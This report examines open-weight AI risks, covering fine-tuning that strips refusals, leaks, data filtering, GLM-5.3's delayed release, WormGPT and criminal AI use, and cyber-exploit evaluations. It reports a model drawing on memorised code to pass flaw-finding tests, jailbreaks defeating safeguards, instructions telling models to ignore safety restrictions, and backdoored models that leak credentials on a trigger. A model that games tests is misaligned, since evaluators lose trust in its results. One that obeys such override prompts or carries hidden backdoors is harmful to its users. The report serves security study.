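Copies also multiply quickly. Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026) recorded 410,074 downloads in a month and listed 37 quantized versions. The download count overstates the number of users, since one organisation may download the same files many times. If Z.ai deleted its page, the downloaded copies and other people's versions would remain.

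Removing a downloaded model's trained refusals is cheap, and Casper and colleagues write that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Businesses can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when they fine-tune it on harmless data. Closed models have a similar weakness if the developer lets customers fine-tune them, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5. But the developer can inspect the training examples and reject the job, although some customers manage to disguise what they are doing.

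### Licences and approved users

Many developers attach a licence that forbids harmful uses. This will do little to stop a fraudster who is already breaking the criminal law. Kapoor and colleagues describe such terms as hard to enforce and easy to ignore. According to Tse and colleagues, people who alter a model and upload the new version to a hosting site do not reliably carry over the original restrictions.

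Licences have more effect on large companies, which can be sued and have reputations to protect. According to *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian company noze, the licence for the full GLM-5.3 model follows the permissive MIT licence almost word for word but adds one condition. A business that runs the model for outside customers, and whose group takes in more than $10 billion over any twelve months, must pass a security review by Z.ai before using it commercially.

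The condition is aimed at the biggest cloud companies, which are well placed to monitor their customers, so a review might lead to better monitoring. The condition does not cover smaller hosts, people with their own hardware, or GLM-5.3-Flash, a version with 321 billion weights that Z.ai published under the ordinary MIT licence. By 2 September people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times.

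A developer can instead give the weights only to people it has approved, as Meta tried to do with LLaMA. Every one of them then has to keep the files secret. If each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *p* of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient of the weights had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak would be about 5 per cent with 50 recipients and about 63 per cent with 1,000. These figures are invented, but they show why restricted downloads suit a small group of auditors better than a whole research community.

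Developers could discourage leaks by watermarking each copy with slight, unique changes to its weights, a method that Casper and colleagues describe. A developer could then trace a leaked file to the person who received it. But tracing the file would not undo the leak, and a capable user can defeat such watermarks with some effort.

Engineers are also looking for ways to release less than a complete, usable model. In split deployment, the user's computer runs part of the model and the developer's server runs the rest. This slows the model down, because the two computers have to communicate for every token. Attackers can also easily reconstruct the missing part when it is small. Another idea is to publish encrypted weights that work only on requests the developer has also encrypted. Existing methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than GLM-5.3 has.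 Casper and colleagues do not consider either arrangement an open-weight release in the usual sense, but think either could serve as a trial stage before one.

### Hosting sites

Most people get open models from a few websites, such as Hugging Face, GitHub and the Chinese platform ModelScope. These sites can remove a model or ask users to identify themselves, and some hosts have removed image models that people used to make sexual pictures of real people. Tse and colleagues regard hosting sites and businesses that deploy models as the main places left for identity checks and monitoring.

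Removing a model from a hosting site makes it harder to find, which helps somewhat against casual misuse. But Casper and colleagues note that hosting sites struggle to identify models that break their rules. A host cannot tell from the weights alone what somebody trained a model to do. It must rely on the uploader's description or run the model and test it, and testing every upload would take a lot of computing power.

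Researchers have developed statistical tests that compare the weights of two models to determine whether they were trained independently. A site that hosts models could use these tests to look for altered copies of a model it has banned, but it could not control copies on other people's servers or in a torrent like the one that spread LLaMA.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Users can remove a model's refusals more easily than they can restore knowledge it never had. Some developers therefore filter documents on dangerous subjects out of the training data. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, call careful selection of training data "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release".

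Much of the evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by O'Brien, Casper and others. They removed material related to biological threats from a model's training data, using a multi-stage filter that took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. The resulting model withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning, each a round of small adjustments to the weights. The filter also discarded many harmless documents, although Tse and colleagues cite the study among several that found no loss of performance on unrelated tasks.

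The model could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers gave it a relevant textbook or scientific paper. Many models can now search the web, so an attacker might be able to make up for the model's missing knowledge this way. A person who knows a subject searches it better than a novice does, and the same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this on large models.

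Wallace and colleagues tried a form of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Casper and colleagues, five of whom had worked on *Deep Ignorance*, think success may depend on how the filtering is done. They also find that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request.

Hacking is a harder case than biology because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Filtering training data seems of little use against phishing, because removing every polite, persuasive business email would leave a model that can't write good ones.

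### Making a model hard to retrain

Developers can also train a model normally and then make it resist later changes. In some versions of this tamper-resistant training, they simulate an attacker's fine-tuning and adjust the weights to reduce its effect.

Developers of defences against fine-tuning often report that their methods withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attacked these defences, even the best held for only several hundred fine-tuning steps. One step can use several examples, so the difference may be smaller than it looks. Defences that lasted longer also tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

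Even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If a defence made the attack a hundred times as expensive, a small business could still afford it. One capable person can publish an altered model for everybody else, so the cost has to deter the most capable person who is willing to share. Casper and colleagues accept that somebody with enough data can undo any safeguard, so a developer can at best make the work burdensome enough to discourage it. Collecting the data may be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing, but they consider this an open question.

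A more recent idea is to concentrate certain abilities in separate parts of the model during training, then publish the model without those parts. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have so far demonstrated this only on a small scale.

### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

A developer can do little after publishing a model's weights, so the period just before publication is valuable. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, planning to release them about two weeks later. The model had become better than the company expected at finding software flaws and building attacks on them. In a statement quoted by traeai, Z.ai said these abilities could help defenders but also created "clear dual-use risks".

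According to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, selected security partners were to test the model in controlled settings while Z.ai strengthened its safeguards. The safeguards were systems that screened risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions. Z.ai also offered to check open-source software projects for flaws, which could let maintainers fix them before attackers had the model.

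The delay seems to have applied only to the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists subscriptions to the hosted model from $18 a month at launch. But the framework that Z.ai later wrote with Concordia AI places general API access after the partners' tests. If subscribers did have the model from the start, Z.ai had two weeks to observe real use while it could still close accounts or change the model.

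Z.ai published the weights on 25 August according to noze, or on 28 August according to KIberblick. From then on, the screening and monitoring protected only Z.ai's own service, since people who ran their own copies could leave them out. Z.ai also could not verify who was using the sensitive functions of a downloaded copy. Safety training was the only safeguard that came with the weights, and users could remove its effects. When Z.ai announced the model, it acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

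Many attackers would not have needed to retrain the model. When the security firm Irregular tested it on simulated attacks, it refused none of the offensive tasks, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that simple techniques got around its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and designed its own tests, but Irregular's result is consistent with Anthropic's. Neither set of results compares the model before and after the delay, so it is unclear how much the extra two weeks improved it.

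A longer period of restricted access can help defenders more. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, another model that could build complete attacks, only to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues write that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They had a head start of several months over anyone waiting for an open model of similar ability, compared with about two weeks for Z.ai's partners.

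Releasing a model in stages also lets a developer change its mind. Tse and colleagues recommend suspending a release if tests show that the model has crossed a danger threshold. If the developer discovers this only after publishing the weights, the remaining options are to warn people and improve society's defences.

### Altered copies that endanger their users

Open models also carry a risk for the people who download them, because somebody may have altered the file. In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated this with a model it called PoisonGPT. Its engineers edited GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon but answered other questions normally. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real one. On a standard test, the altered model scored almost the same as the original.

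An altered model can do much more harm with access to a company's files than by giving a false answer about the Moon. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes an experiment by the security company ProjectDiscovery with one of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models. Using a public dataset and a rented processor, the researchers hid a backdoor in the model, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. When they used the model in OpenAI's coding program Codex, it disclosed a project's login credentials as soon as the trigger appeared. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's weights.

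Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such a backdoor. If the trigger is a string of ten lower-case letters, a tester would have to guess it by chance from 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, possibilities.

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance advising businesses to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves. The main tool for this is a cryptographic signature. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the model file and signs it with a secret key. The user then computes the fingerprint of the downloaded file and checks it against the signature, using the publisher's public key. If anyone has changed even one weight, the fingerprints will differ and the check will fail. If EleutherAI had signed its models, users who checked for its signature could have discovered that PoisonGPT was not the original.

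A valid signature does not prove that the publisher's own model is safe. Researchers at the security company F5 Labs point out that developers seldom disclose their training data and that users have no guarantee about what happened during training. Signing also doesn't fit well with the way people use open models, because quantization changes the file and the developer's signature no longer matches. The makers of the 37 quantized versions of GLM-5.3 would each have to sign their own files, and users would have to decide whether to trust them.

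Developers have often distributed models in a format called Pickle, which can run any program hidden in the file when a user loads it, and attackers have exploited this. Hosting sites scan for such files, but F5 Labs warns against treating a scan as a guarantee that a file is safe. A newer format, Safetensors, which Z.ai used for GLM-5.3, avoids the problem by storing the weights as plain data, but it does not protect against a backdoor in the weights themselves.

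## Did the predicted wave of fraud, malware and disinformation arrive?

A few days after LLaMA leaked in March 2023, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *The LLaMA is out of the bag* that people should rethink the risk of malicious use if there were still no reports of it after the model had been in circulation for a few months. They knew of no documented case outside a research study, they wrote, although experts had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time and only slightly weaker models such as GPT-J had been freely available for years.

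Narayanan and Kapoor also had a reason to expect little change. Lies were already very easy to produce, a point they took from the philosopher Seth Lazar, so making them easier to produce would not help propagandists much. Spammers probably have less trouble writing emails than finding the few people who will fall for the scam. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that criminals were escaping notice, because plenty of less sinister misuse, such as machine-written homework, had come to light.

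To support the point about spam, Narayanan and Kapoor cited a well-known paper in which Cormac Herley argued that Nigerian scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. They later added a correction because Jenna Burrell, who had spent years doing research on the ground, pointed out that Herley relied on thought experiments. He assumed that scammers had no need to mention Nigeria because they could easily move money from other countries, but they could not. Their stories had also become more plausible over time, whereas his theory implied the opposite. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that this was a compelling reason not to rely on Herley's account of Nigerian scams. The copy of their essay at the Knight First Amendment Institute lacks the correction. Without Herley's theory, it is easier to believe that better writing would help a scammer, though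 finding victims may still be harder.

Narayanan and Kapoor named two findings that would count against publishing models: that criminals were using malware that relied on a language model in real attacks, and that open models enabled more of this misuse than ChatGPT already did. They thought the biggest threat from language models in both fraud and disinformation was probably their ability to talk to each target individually, which persuades people better than sending everyone the same message.

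### WormGPT

In one widely reported case, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer began selling WormGPT, a chatbot without the usual refusals, on the hacking forum HackForums in 2023. According to Krebs on Security (2023), a news site about cybercrime, licences cost between €500 and €5,000, and the programmer said that about 200 customers had paid. He also said that WormGPT had used GPT-J, an open model EleutherAI published in 2021, from the start. If so, WormGPT did not depend on the LLaMA leak.

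In July the security company SlashNext asked WormGPT for an email that would trick an employee into paying a fake invoice. Daniel Kelley, who wrote up the test, called the result "remarkably persuasive". Two of the first readers to comment on the Krebs article thought the email had all the usual warning signs. The test showed that WormGPT would write such an email, but not how many people would have paid the invoice or whether ChatGPT would have written a worse one. WormGPT's programmer said it was no different from ChatGPT with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's trained refusals, except that his dataset was big.

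By August he was adding restrictions to WormGPT. He told Krebs that it now blocked questions about murder, drug trafficking, kidnapping, ransomware and financial crime, and that he was working on blocking fake-invoice emails. He still promised forum users malware that almost no antivirus program would detect. He could restrict the model because customers used it through his service and never received the weights.

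WormGPT's business was probably smaller than the publicity suggested. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an Indiana University study of underground AI services, traced payments to two of WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses. Between 20 July and 12 September 2023, the addresses received 84 payments worth $28,325, or about $337 each. Two hundred customers paying the lowest price Krebs reported would have brought in €100,000, so either many sales went through other channels or the programmer exaggerated. The researchers paid for access and never received it, and forum users made the same complaint.

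WormGPT's sellers closed the project and blamed media pressure. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) quotes a farewell message from an unnamed service that matches WormGPT. In it, the supposed developers admitted that their product was just an unrestricted ChatGPT running on GPT-J, and that anyone could do as well or better by jailbreaking the real ChatGPT. WormGPT confirms Europol's forecast that people would sell "dark" chatbots, and shows that an open model was good enough to start such a business. None of these accounts connects WormGPT with a particular victim.

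### What the underground services ran on

WormGPT may have been unusual in using an open model. Lin and colleagues searched 13,353 listings posted on nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023, and found 14 AI services for sale. They also found 198 free chatbots that would produce malicious material, hosted on Poe and FlowGPT, ordinary websites where people build and share chatbots.

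All but two of the free chatbots ran on closed models, mostly OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Of the seven paid services whose model the researchers could identify, six used OpenAI's models and one used an altered version of Llama 2. The figure for the free chatbots partly reflects which models the two websites offered, and all these figures come from a time when open models were much weaker than they are now. Still, most of the people selling AI to criminals in 2023 chose closed models even though open ones were available.

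That choice left them dependent on OpenAI. When the company retired two older models in January 2024, three of the paid services stopped working. Lin and colleagues alerted the two websites hosting the free chatbots in autumn 2023, but 150 of the 198 chatbots were still available in March 2024.

The best of the services produced malicious code that compiled about two-thirds of the time, and the worst produced code that compiled 5 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked for programs to attack two particular vulnerabilities, 22 of the results compiled, but none of them worked.

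### An experiment with phishing emails

Lin and colleagues also tested how well people recognised the services' phishing. They recruited 83 US adults through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants each judged whether nine emails and nine websites were phishing. The items were a random mix of genuine examples, older phishing made by people, and phishing made by the AI services.

| Source of the material | Emails judged to be phishing | Websites judged to be phishing |
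|---|---|---|
| Underground AI services | 78% | 73% |
| Human criminals | 69% | 58% |
| Genuine senders and companies | just under 40% | 45% |

Participants caught the AI services' emails more often than those written by human criminals. The researchers attributed this partly to tactics, since most of the AI-written emails urgently demanded account details or money, while most of the human-written ones invited the reader to get in touch or open a document.

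The participants, unlike most busy employees, knew they were looking for phishing, and they were suspicious enough to reject many genuine emails. The researchers also hid the senders' addresses, which often reveal a fraud. The AI services had written generic messages, so the experiment did not test the personalized emails that people feared most in 2023. It is good evidence that the early services wrote mediocre phishing, but we can infer little from it about what a current model could do for a gang that researches its victims.

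The researchers also looked for the services' output in real crimes. They compared their samples with 71 recent phishing emails and 36,343 phishing web pages and found no match close enough to suggest a common origin. But this search could easily have missed widespread use, because a language model usually words its answer differently each time and 71 emails is a tiny sample of the world's phishing.

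### What forum users said about the tools

Hughes and colleagues studied how people on cybercrime forums talked about AI. They collected 97,895 threads that forum users had started between November 2022 and December 2025, and read about 3,200 closely. One of the researchers read more than 20,000 further discussions. (They also used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss to help pick out relevant threads, and ran it locally so that the data stayed under their control.)

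In most of the discussion of WormGPT and similar services, people asked for free access or speculated about the future. People who had tried them complained that they could not produce usable code without expert help, and the researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had succeeded with them. From early 2024 the discussion shifted to jailbreaking mainstream chatbots. By the end of that year jailbreaks had become harder to find, and most stopped working within a week.

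Jailbreaks for downloaded models keep working, so forum users began to share those instead. But they found these models slower and generally much less useful, and running them took a lot of computing power. Hughes and colleagues concluded that the safeguards on mainstream models were making large-scale criminal use harder for beginners. If that is right, criminals will gain more from open models as they catch up with closed ones.

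AI had made the most difference in schemes that were already highly automated, such as search-engine fraud, social media bots and some kinds of romance scam. Experienced programmers used ordinary chatbots to save time, often on legitimate work. The study covers small-time criminals, not organised crime or governments. People with a profitable method may also keep quiet about it, but the researchers reply that many forum users are trying to sell something or gain a reputation, so real breakthroughs should have produced far more boasting.

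Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl offered an economic explanation in *Beyond the Hype*, published in August 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank in London. They argued that criminals seldom abandon a method that makes money. Ransomware gangs, which lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment, already have more potential victims than they can handle. When the Cl0p gang obtained data relating to more than a thousand victims at once, it showed signs of struggling to manage them all. Lyne and MacColl expect gangs to adopt AI agents widely only if their existing methods become much less profitable.

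### Malware that asks a model for instructions

The first of Narayanan and Kapoor's two conditions came true in July 2025. Ukraine's computer emergency team learned that attackers posing as ministry officials were emailing government bodies from hijacked accounts. According to The Hacker News (2025), the emails carried LameHug, a program that used a language model to write its commands during the attack. The team linked it with medium confidence to APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian state. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, describes it as the first known malware to use a language model in this way.

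The model was Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder, but the attackers did not run it themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which calls the program PromptSteal, reports that it queried the model through Hugging Face, probably with stolen credentials. Hugging Face could therefore have cut off the attackers' access. The model's contribution was also modest. It wrote commands for collecting documents and information about the computer, which conventional malware collects using commands written in advance.

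Google's analysts found a similar program, PromptFlux, that used the company's closed Gemini model to rewrite its own code. It was still in development, and Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it. Billy Leonard, a technical lead on the team, told Axios (*AI-powered malware is here*, 2025) that the team was concerned about hackers weakening the safeguards of downloaded models, but he did not think disaster was imminent. Specialists who respond to attacks told Axios that most attackers still relied on familiar methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords, and did not need AI.

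In 2025, the security company ESET identified PromptLock as AI-powered ransomware, but it was an academic prototype. Researchers at New York University had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, without marking it as research. It did not work outside the laboratory, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. Their paper, *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), reported that even modest open-weight models could carry out a simulated attack from start to finish. The prototype could not spread through a network and had no advanced means of avoiding detection. PromptLock is evidence of what open models make possible, but it should not be counted as a real attack.

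### Disinformation

Evidence from underground markets is less informative about propaganda, because a government or political campaign that wanted false stories could get them elsewhere. Only three of the 14 services that Lin and colleagues found offered to write misinformation, compared with ten that offered phishing emails, and none of the three advertised an example. This suggests little demand among ordinary criminals.

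Hughes and colleagues' findings about bots may be more important. Kapoor and his co-authors objected in 2024 that writing is a small part of a propagandist's work, because maintaining false accounts is harder. If AI also makes the accounts easier to run, that objection is weaker. Both closed and open models could have this effect.

Neither study examined how false stories affected the people who read them, so neither can show whether AI-written propaganda affected an election. Even with a count of machine-written posts, researchers would need to know how many voters saw them and whether the posts changed what those voters believed or did. Researchers might also never see false information aimed at communities they don't belong to. One reader told Narayanan and Kapoor that people from Central and South America living in the United States had described an astonishing amount of false information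 aimed at them.

### Would anyone notice the misuse of a downloaded model?

By September 2026 criminals were using AI widely enough that its developers regularly reported cases. In RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, George Balston cited a Cambodia-based operation that used ChatGPT to commit investment and romance fraud and to impersonate law-enforcement officers. These frauds depend on holding a conversation, the ability that had worried Narayanan and Kapoor in 2023. Balston concluded that most documented criminal activity had involved closed models.

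Misuse is easier to detect on closed models because their developers can monitor how they are used, which developers of downloaded models cannot do. OpenAI found the Cambodian network among its own users, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a case in which Anthropic detected dangerous biological research on its service and banned the accounts.

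Narayanan and Kapoor had met a version of this objection in 2023. Their colleague Matt Salganik pointed out that biologists who count wild animals give extra weight to species that are hard to spot, and asked whether malicious uses of AI might be hard to spot too. The correction is simple:

estimated cases = documented cases ÷ share of cases that come to light

Balston's finding cannot establish that criminals prefer closed models, because crimes involving open models may come to light less often. In an invented example, investigators have documented 100 crimes involving closed models and 10 involving open ones. If one in five closed-model crimes comes to light but only one in fifty open-model crimes, the estimate is 500 crimes of each kind, although 91 per cent of the documented cases involved closed models. None of the studies above measured what share of either kind actually comes to light.

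The reply to Salganik was that software could recognise machine-written text fairly well in bulk, so a large hidden wave was implausible. Such software might show how much text was machine-written, but not whether open models wrote it.

Some of the other evidence does not depend on developers monitoring their users. Lin and colleagues examined the criminal services, Hughes and colleagues read forum users' posts, and Ukrainian officials discovered LameHug from the emails it arrived in. The first two sources suggest that criminals tended to use closed models, which makes it less likely that Balston's finding only reflects where people looked. But both describe a period when open models were worse, and neither covers the most capable criminals.

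Criminals can also use open models running on other people's computers. In January 2026, *Silent Brothers*, a joint project by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, reported 175,108 computers in 130 countries that were running language models through the program Ollama and were reachable from the public internet. Most appeared only intermittently, and about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. An intruder could send work to such a computer while its owner paid for the electricity. At least 201 of the computers, about one in 870, had instructions telling the model to ignore its safety restrictions. The scan did not show anyone exploiting the computers, and an owner may have harmless reasons for wanting an uncensored model.

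The most capable open models are harder to use in secret, since few gangs own the hardware to run them. Balston estimated that equipment for Kimi K3 would cost at least £220,000 to buy or £31,000 a month to rent. But the companies that host such models may not monitor their use closely. Balston reviewed five of these companies' published documentation and found no description of a compulsory filter on all requests and answers.

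A gang that poses as a firm's suppliers can use a much less capable model than Kimi K3. It could write its emails with a small model on an ordinary computer, and then only email providers, banks and victims could notice the fraud.

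## Can open models now find and exploit software flaws?

Current language models can easily write a persuasive email, but breaking into a computer through a software flaw is much harder. When Kapoor and colleagues assessed that danger in February 2024, they knew of no case of anyone maliciously using an open model to find such flaws. They judged the added risk to be low, partly on the explicit assumption that defenders would keep better tools than attackers.

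Researchers at the University of Illinois gave several models descriptions of 15 known vulnerabilities and asked for exploits, or working attacks that use them. GPT-4 succeeded with 87 per cent of them, and the other models, including open ones from Meta and Mistral AI, succeeded with none, according to ITPro's *AI's use as a hacking tool has been overhyped*. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 succeeded with 7 per cent. In July 2025 the security company Forescout tried 50 models on similar tasks. All 16 open models did badly, and Forescout called them unsuitable "even for basic vulnerability research", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMs Fall Short in Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation*.

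By the autumn of 2026, researchers had used an open model to build complete attacks on a web browser.

### From a flaw to a successful attack

An attacker first needs a flaw, which may be one that nobody else knows about (a "zero-day") or one that the software's makers have fixed but some users have not yet patched. The second kind is easier to find, because the published fix shows where the problem was. The patch gap is the time between the fix's release and the user's update.

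Many flaws only make a program crash. To do more, an attacker has to turn the flaw into some form of control, such as the ability to read data the program should keep private. Browsers and operating systems also have several layers of protection, so the attacker often has to combine several flaws into a chain. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, wrote that Anthropic's main worry about Claude Mythos Preview was that it could do both, whereas earlier models had mostly got stuck.

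In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes and 8 of 21 Windows fixes. The paper identifies exploit-building as the step that used to depend most on scarce experts, but acknowledges that attackers must still spend time and money finding computers that run the vulnerable version, delivering the attack and avoiding detection. A criminal who gets in must then find something worth stealing and a way to sell it.

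An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step, given that the earlier steps have worked. An attack with six steps that each succeed 80 per cent of the time succeeds about 26 per cent of the time. If a model raises the chance of success at one step from 10 to 80 per cent and nothing else changes, the whole attack becomes eight times as likely to work.

### How many months behind?

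The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the cyber abilities of two open models from 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 preceded GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai held back for two weeks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the open models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

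The shorter figure comes from 70 small tasks. A data analyst with little knowledge of security could do some of them, while eight would normally require someone with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier.

The longer figure comes from "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than small tasks. The network also had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeded there might be caught quickly in a well-run company.

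Open models were also cheaper to run. A full-length run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far as the others. AISI warned that its estimate might not hold, because GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models from February 2026, but two closed models released in April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were much better at hacking.

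The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 about level with the best closed model of February. One of its tests was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed with the security company Bugcrowd. The test uses 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs embedded in web pages. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix, and earns points for each stage it reaches between a crash and complete control. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, GPT-5.5 scored 41 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent.

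CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards for these tests to measure the models' full capabilities, but members of the public would face those safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks with no stated bad purpose. A criminal may therefore get more help from a weaker open model than from a stronger closed one, and the gap in test scores does not measure this difference in help.

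In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2, but never reached the final stage, where an attacker can run any program on the target. The leading closed models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average.

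On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading closed models. It completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. Small differences in reliability add up over 32 steps. If every step were equally hard, a model with a 98.4 per cent chance of passing each one would finish six times in ten, and a model with a 93 per cent chance would finish only once in ten. In practice, the steps vary in difficulty and models tend to stall at particular ones. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly defended business network by itself if somebody told it to and gave it a way in.

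### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and published its own comparison with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Baptista and Chen reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 scored 78. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-building tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. GLM-5.3 completed only 25 more tasks in the extra four hours, compared with 66 more for Mythos 5, so the open model seems to have run out of problems it could solve much sooner.

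In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found a much smaller gap between GLM-5.3 and the older Mythos Preview. Each model made 410 attempts to build a complete exploit for the ExploitBench vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times (12 per cent) and Mythos Preview 56 times (14 per cent) (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Chance could easily produce a difference that small. On Anthropic's own set of 100 harder tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 per cent of cases and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that two other open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero.

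These percentages count attempts, so they aren't directly comparable with figures that count vulnerabilities. In Bugcrowd's earlier runs of ExploitBench, Mythos, with occasional hints from people, reached the final stage for 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities, or 51 per cent. Bugcrowd's David Brumley cautioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* that Chrome is an unusually sophisticated target and that results for other software might differ.

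Anthropic's researchers then used GLM-5.3 to look for unreported flaws. In one session it found several in a browser and combined them into an attack that let a malicious web page read any file on a visitor's computer. It also found exploitable flaws in the software that controls wireless and graphics hardware. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a chained exploit from two already public flaws in eight hours. The work took 20 minutes of a person's attention and cost $20.40.

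Anthropic had a commercial interest in these findings beyond its rivalry with Z.ai. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and asking governments to regulate AI more strictly, and a report that a free Chinese model was dangerous suited both purposes. Anthropic also chose to compare GLM-5.3 with a model from April, which makes GLM-5.3 look closer to the frontier than it does in Z.ai's comparison with Mythos 5.

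But evaluators without Anthropic's interest found much the same progress. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for cybersecurity and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

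Irregular based its 13 simulated attacks on real incidents, and GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, but the two sets of tests were not identical.

Irregular also found a reason to be careful with scores for finding flaws. Its researchers planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs they examined, the model drew on its memory of the original code, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Sometimes this gave it an early clue, and sometimes it only confirmed what the model had already worked out. Such memory would be much less useful for finding a flaw that was already in the original code. Irregular had seen closed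 models draw on memory in the same way.

### October 2026

Five serious security problems became public between 16 and 23 October 2026. Some people called it "Black October". Hacktron, a company that sells AI-assisted security testing, followed up each case at the end of the month.

| Affected product | Fix or containment | Known attacks by the end of October |
|---|---|---|
| PHP, a programming language used by most websites | 21 October | Attackers took over 24 firewalls |
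| Brotli, a data-compression tool built into other software | 21 October | The US government listed the flaw as exploited, but few details are public |
| Plex, a media server mostly used at home | Early August | Attackers installed cryptocurrency miners |
| GitLab, a system for storing and sharing code | 21 October | None reported, but attackers tried to use an earlier flaw |
| eMudhra, an issuer of website security certificates | Browser makers began blocking the weak keys on 17 October | None confirmed |

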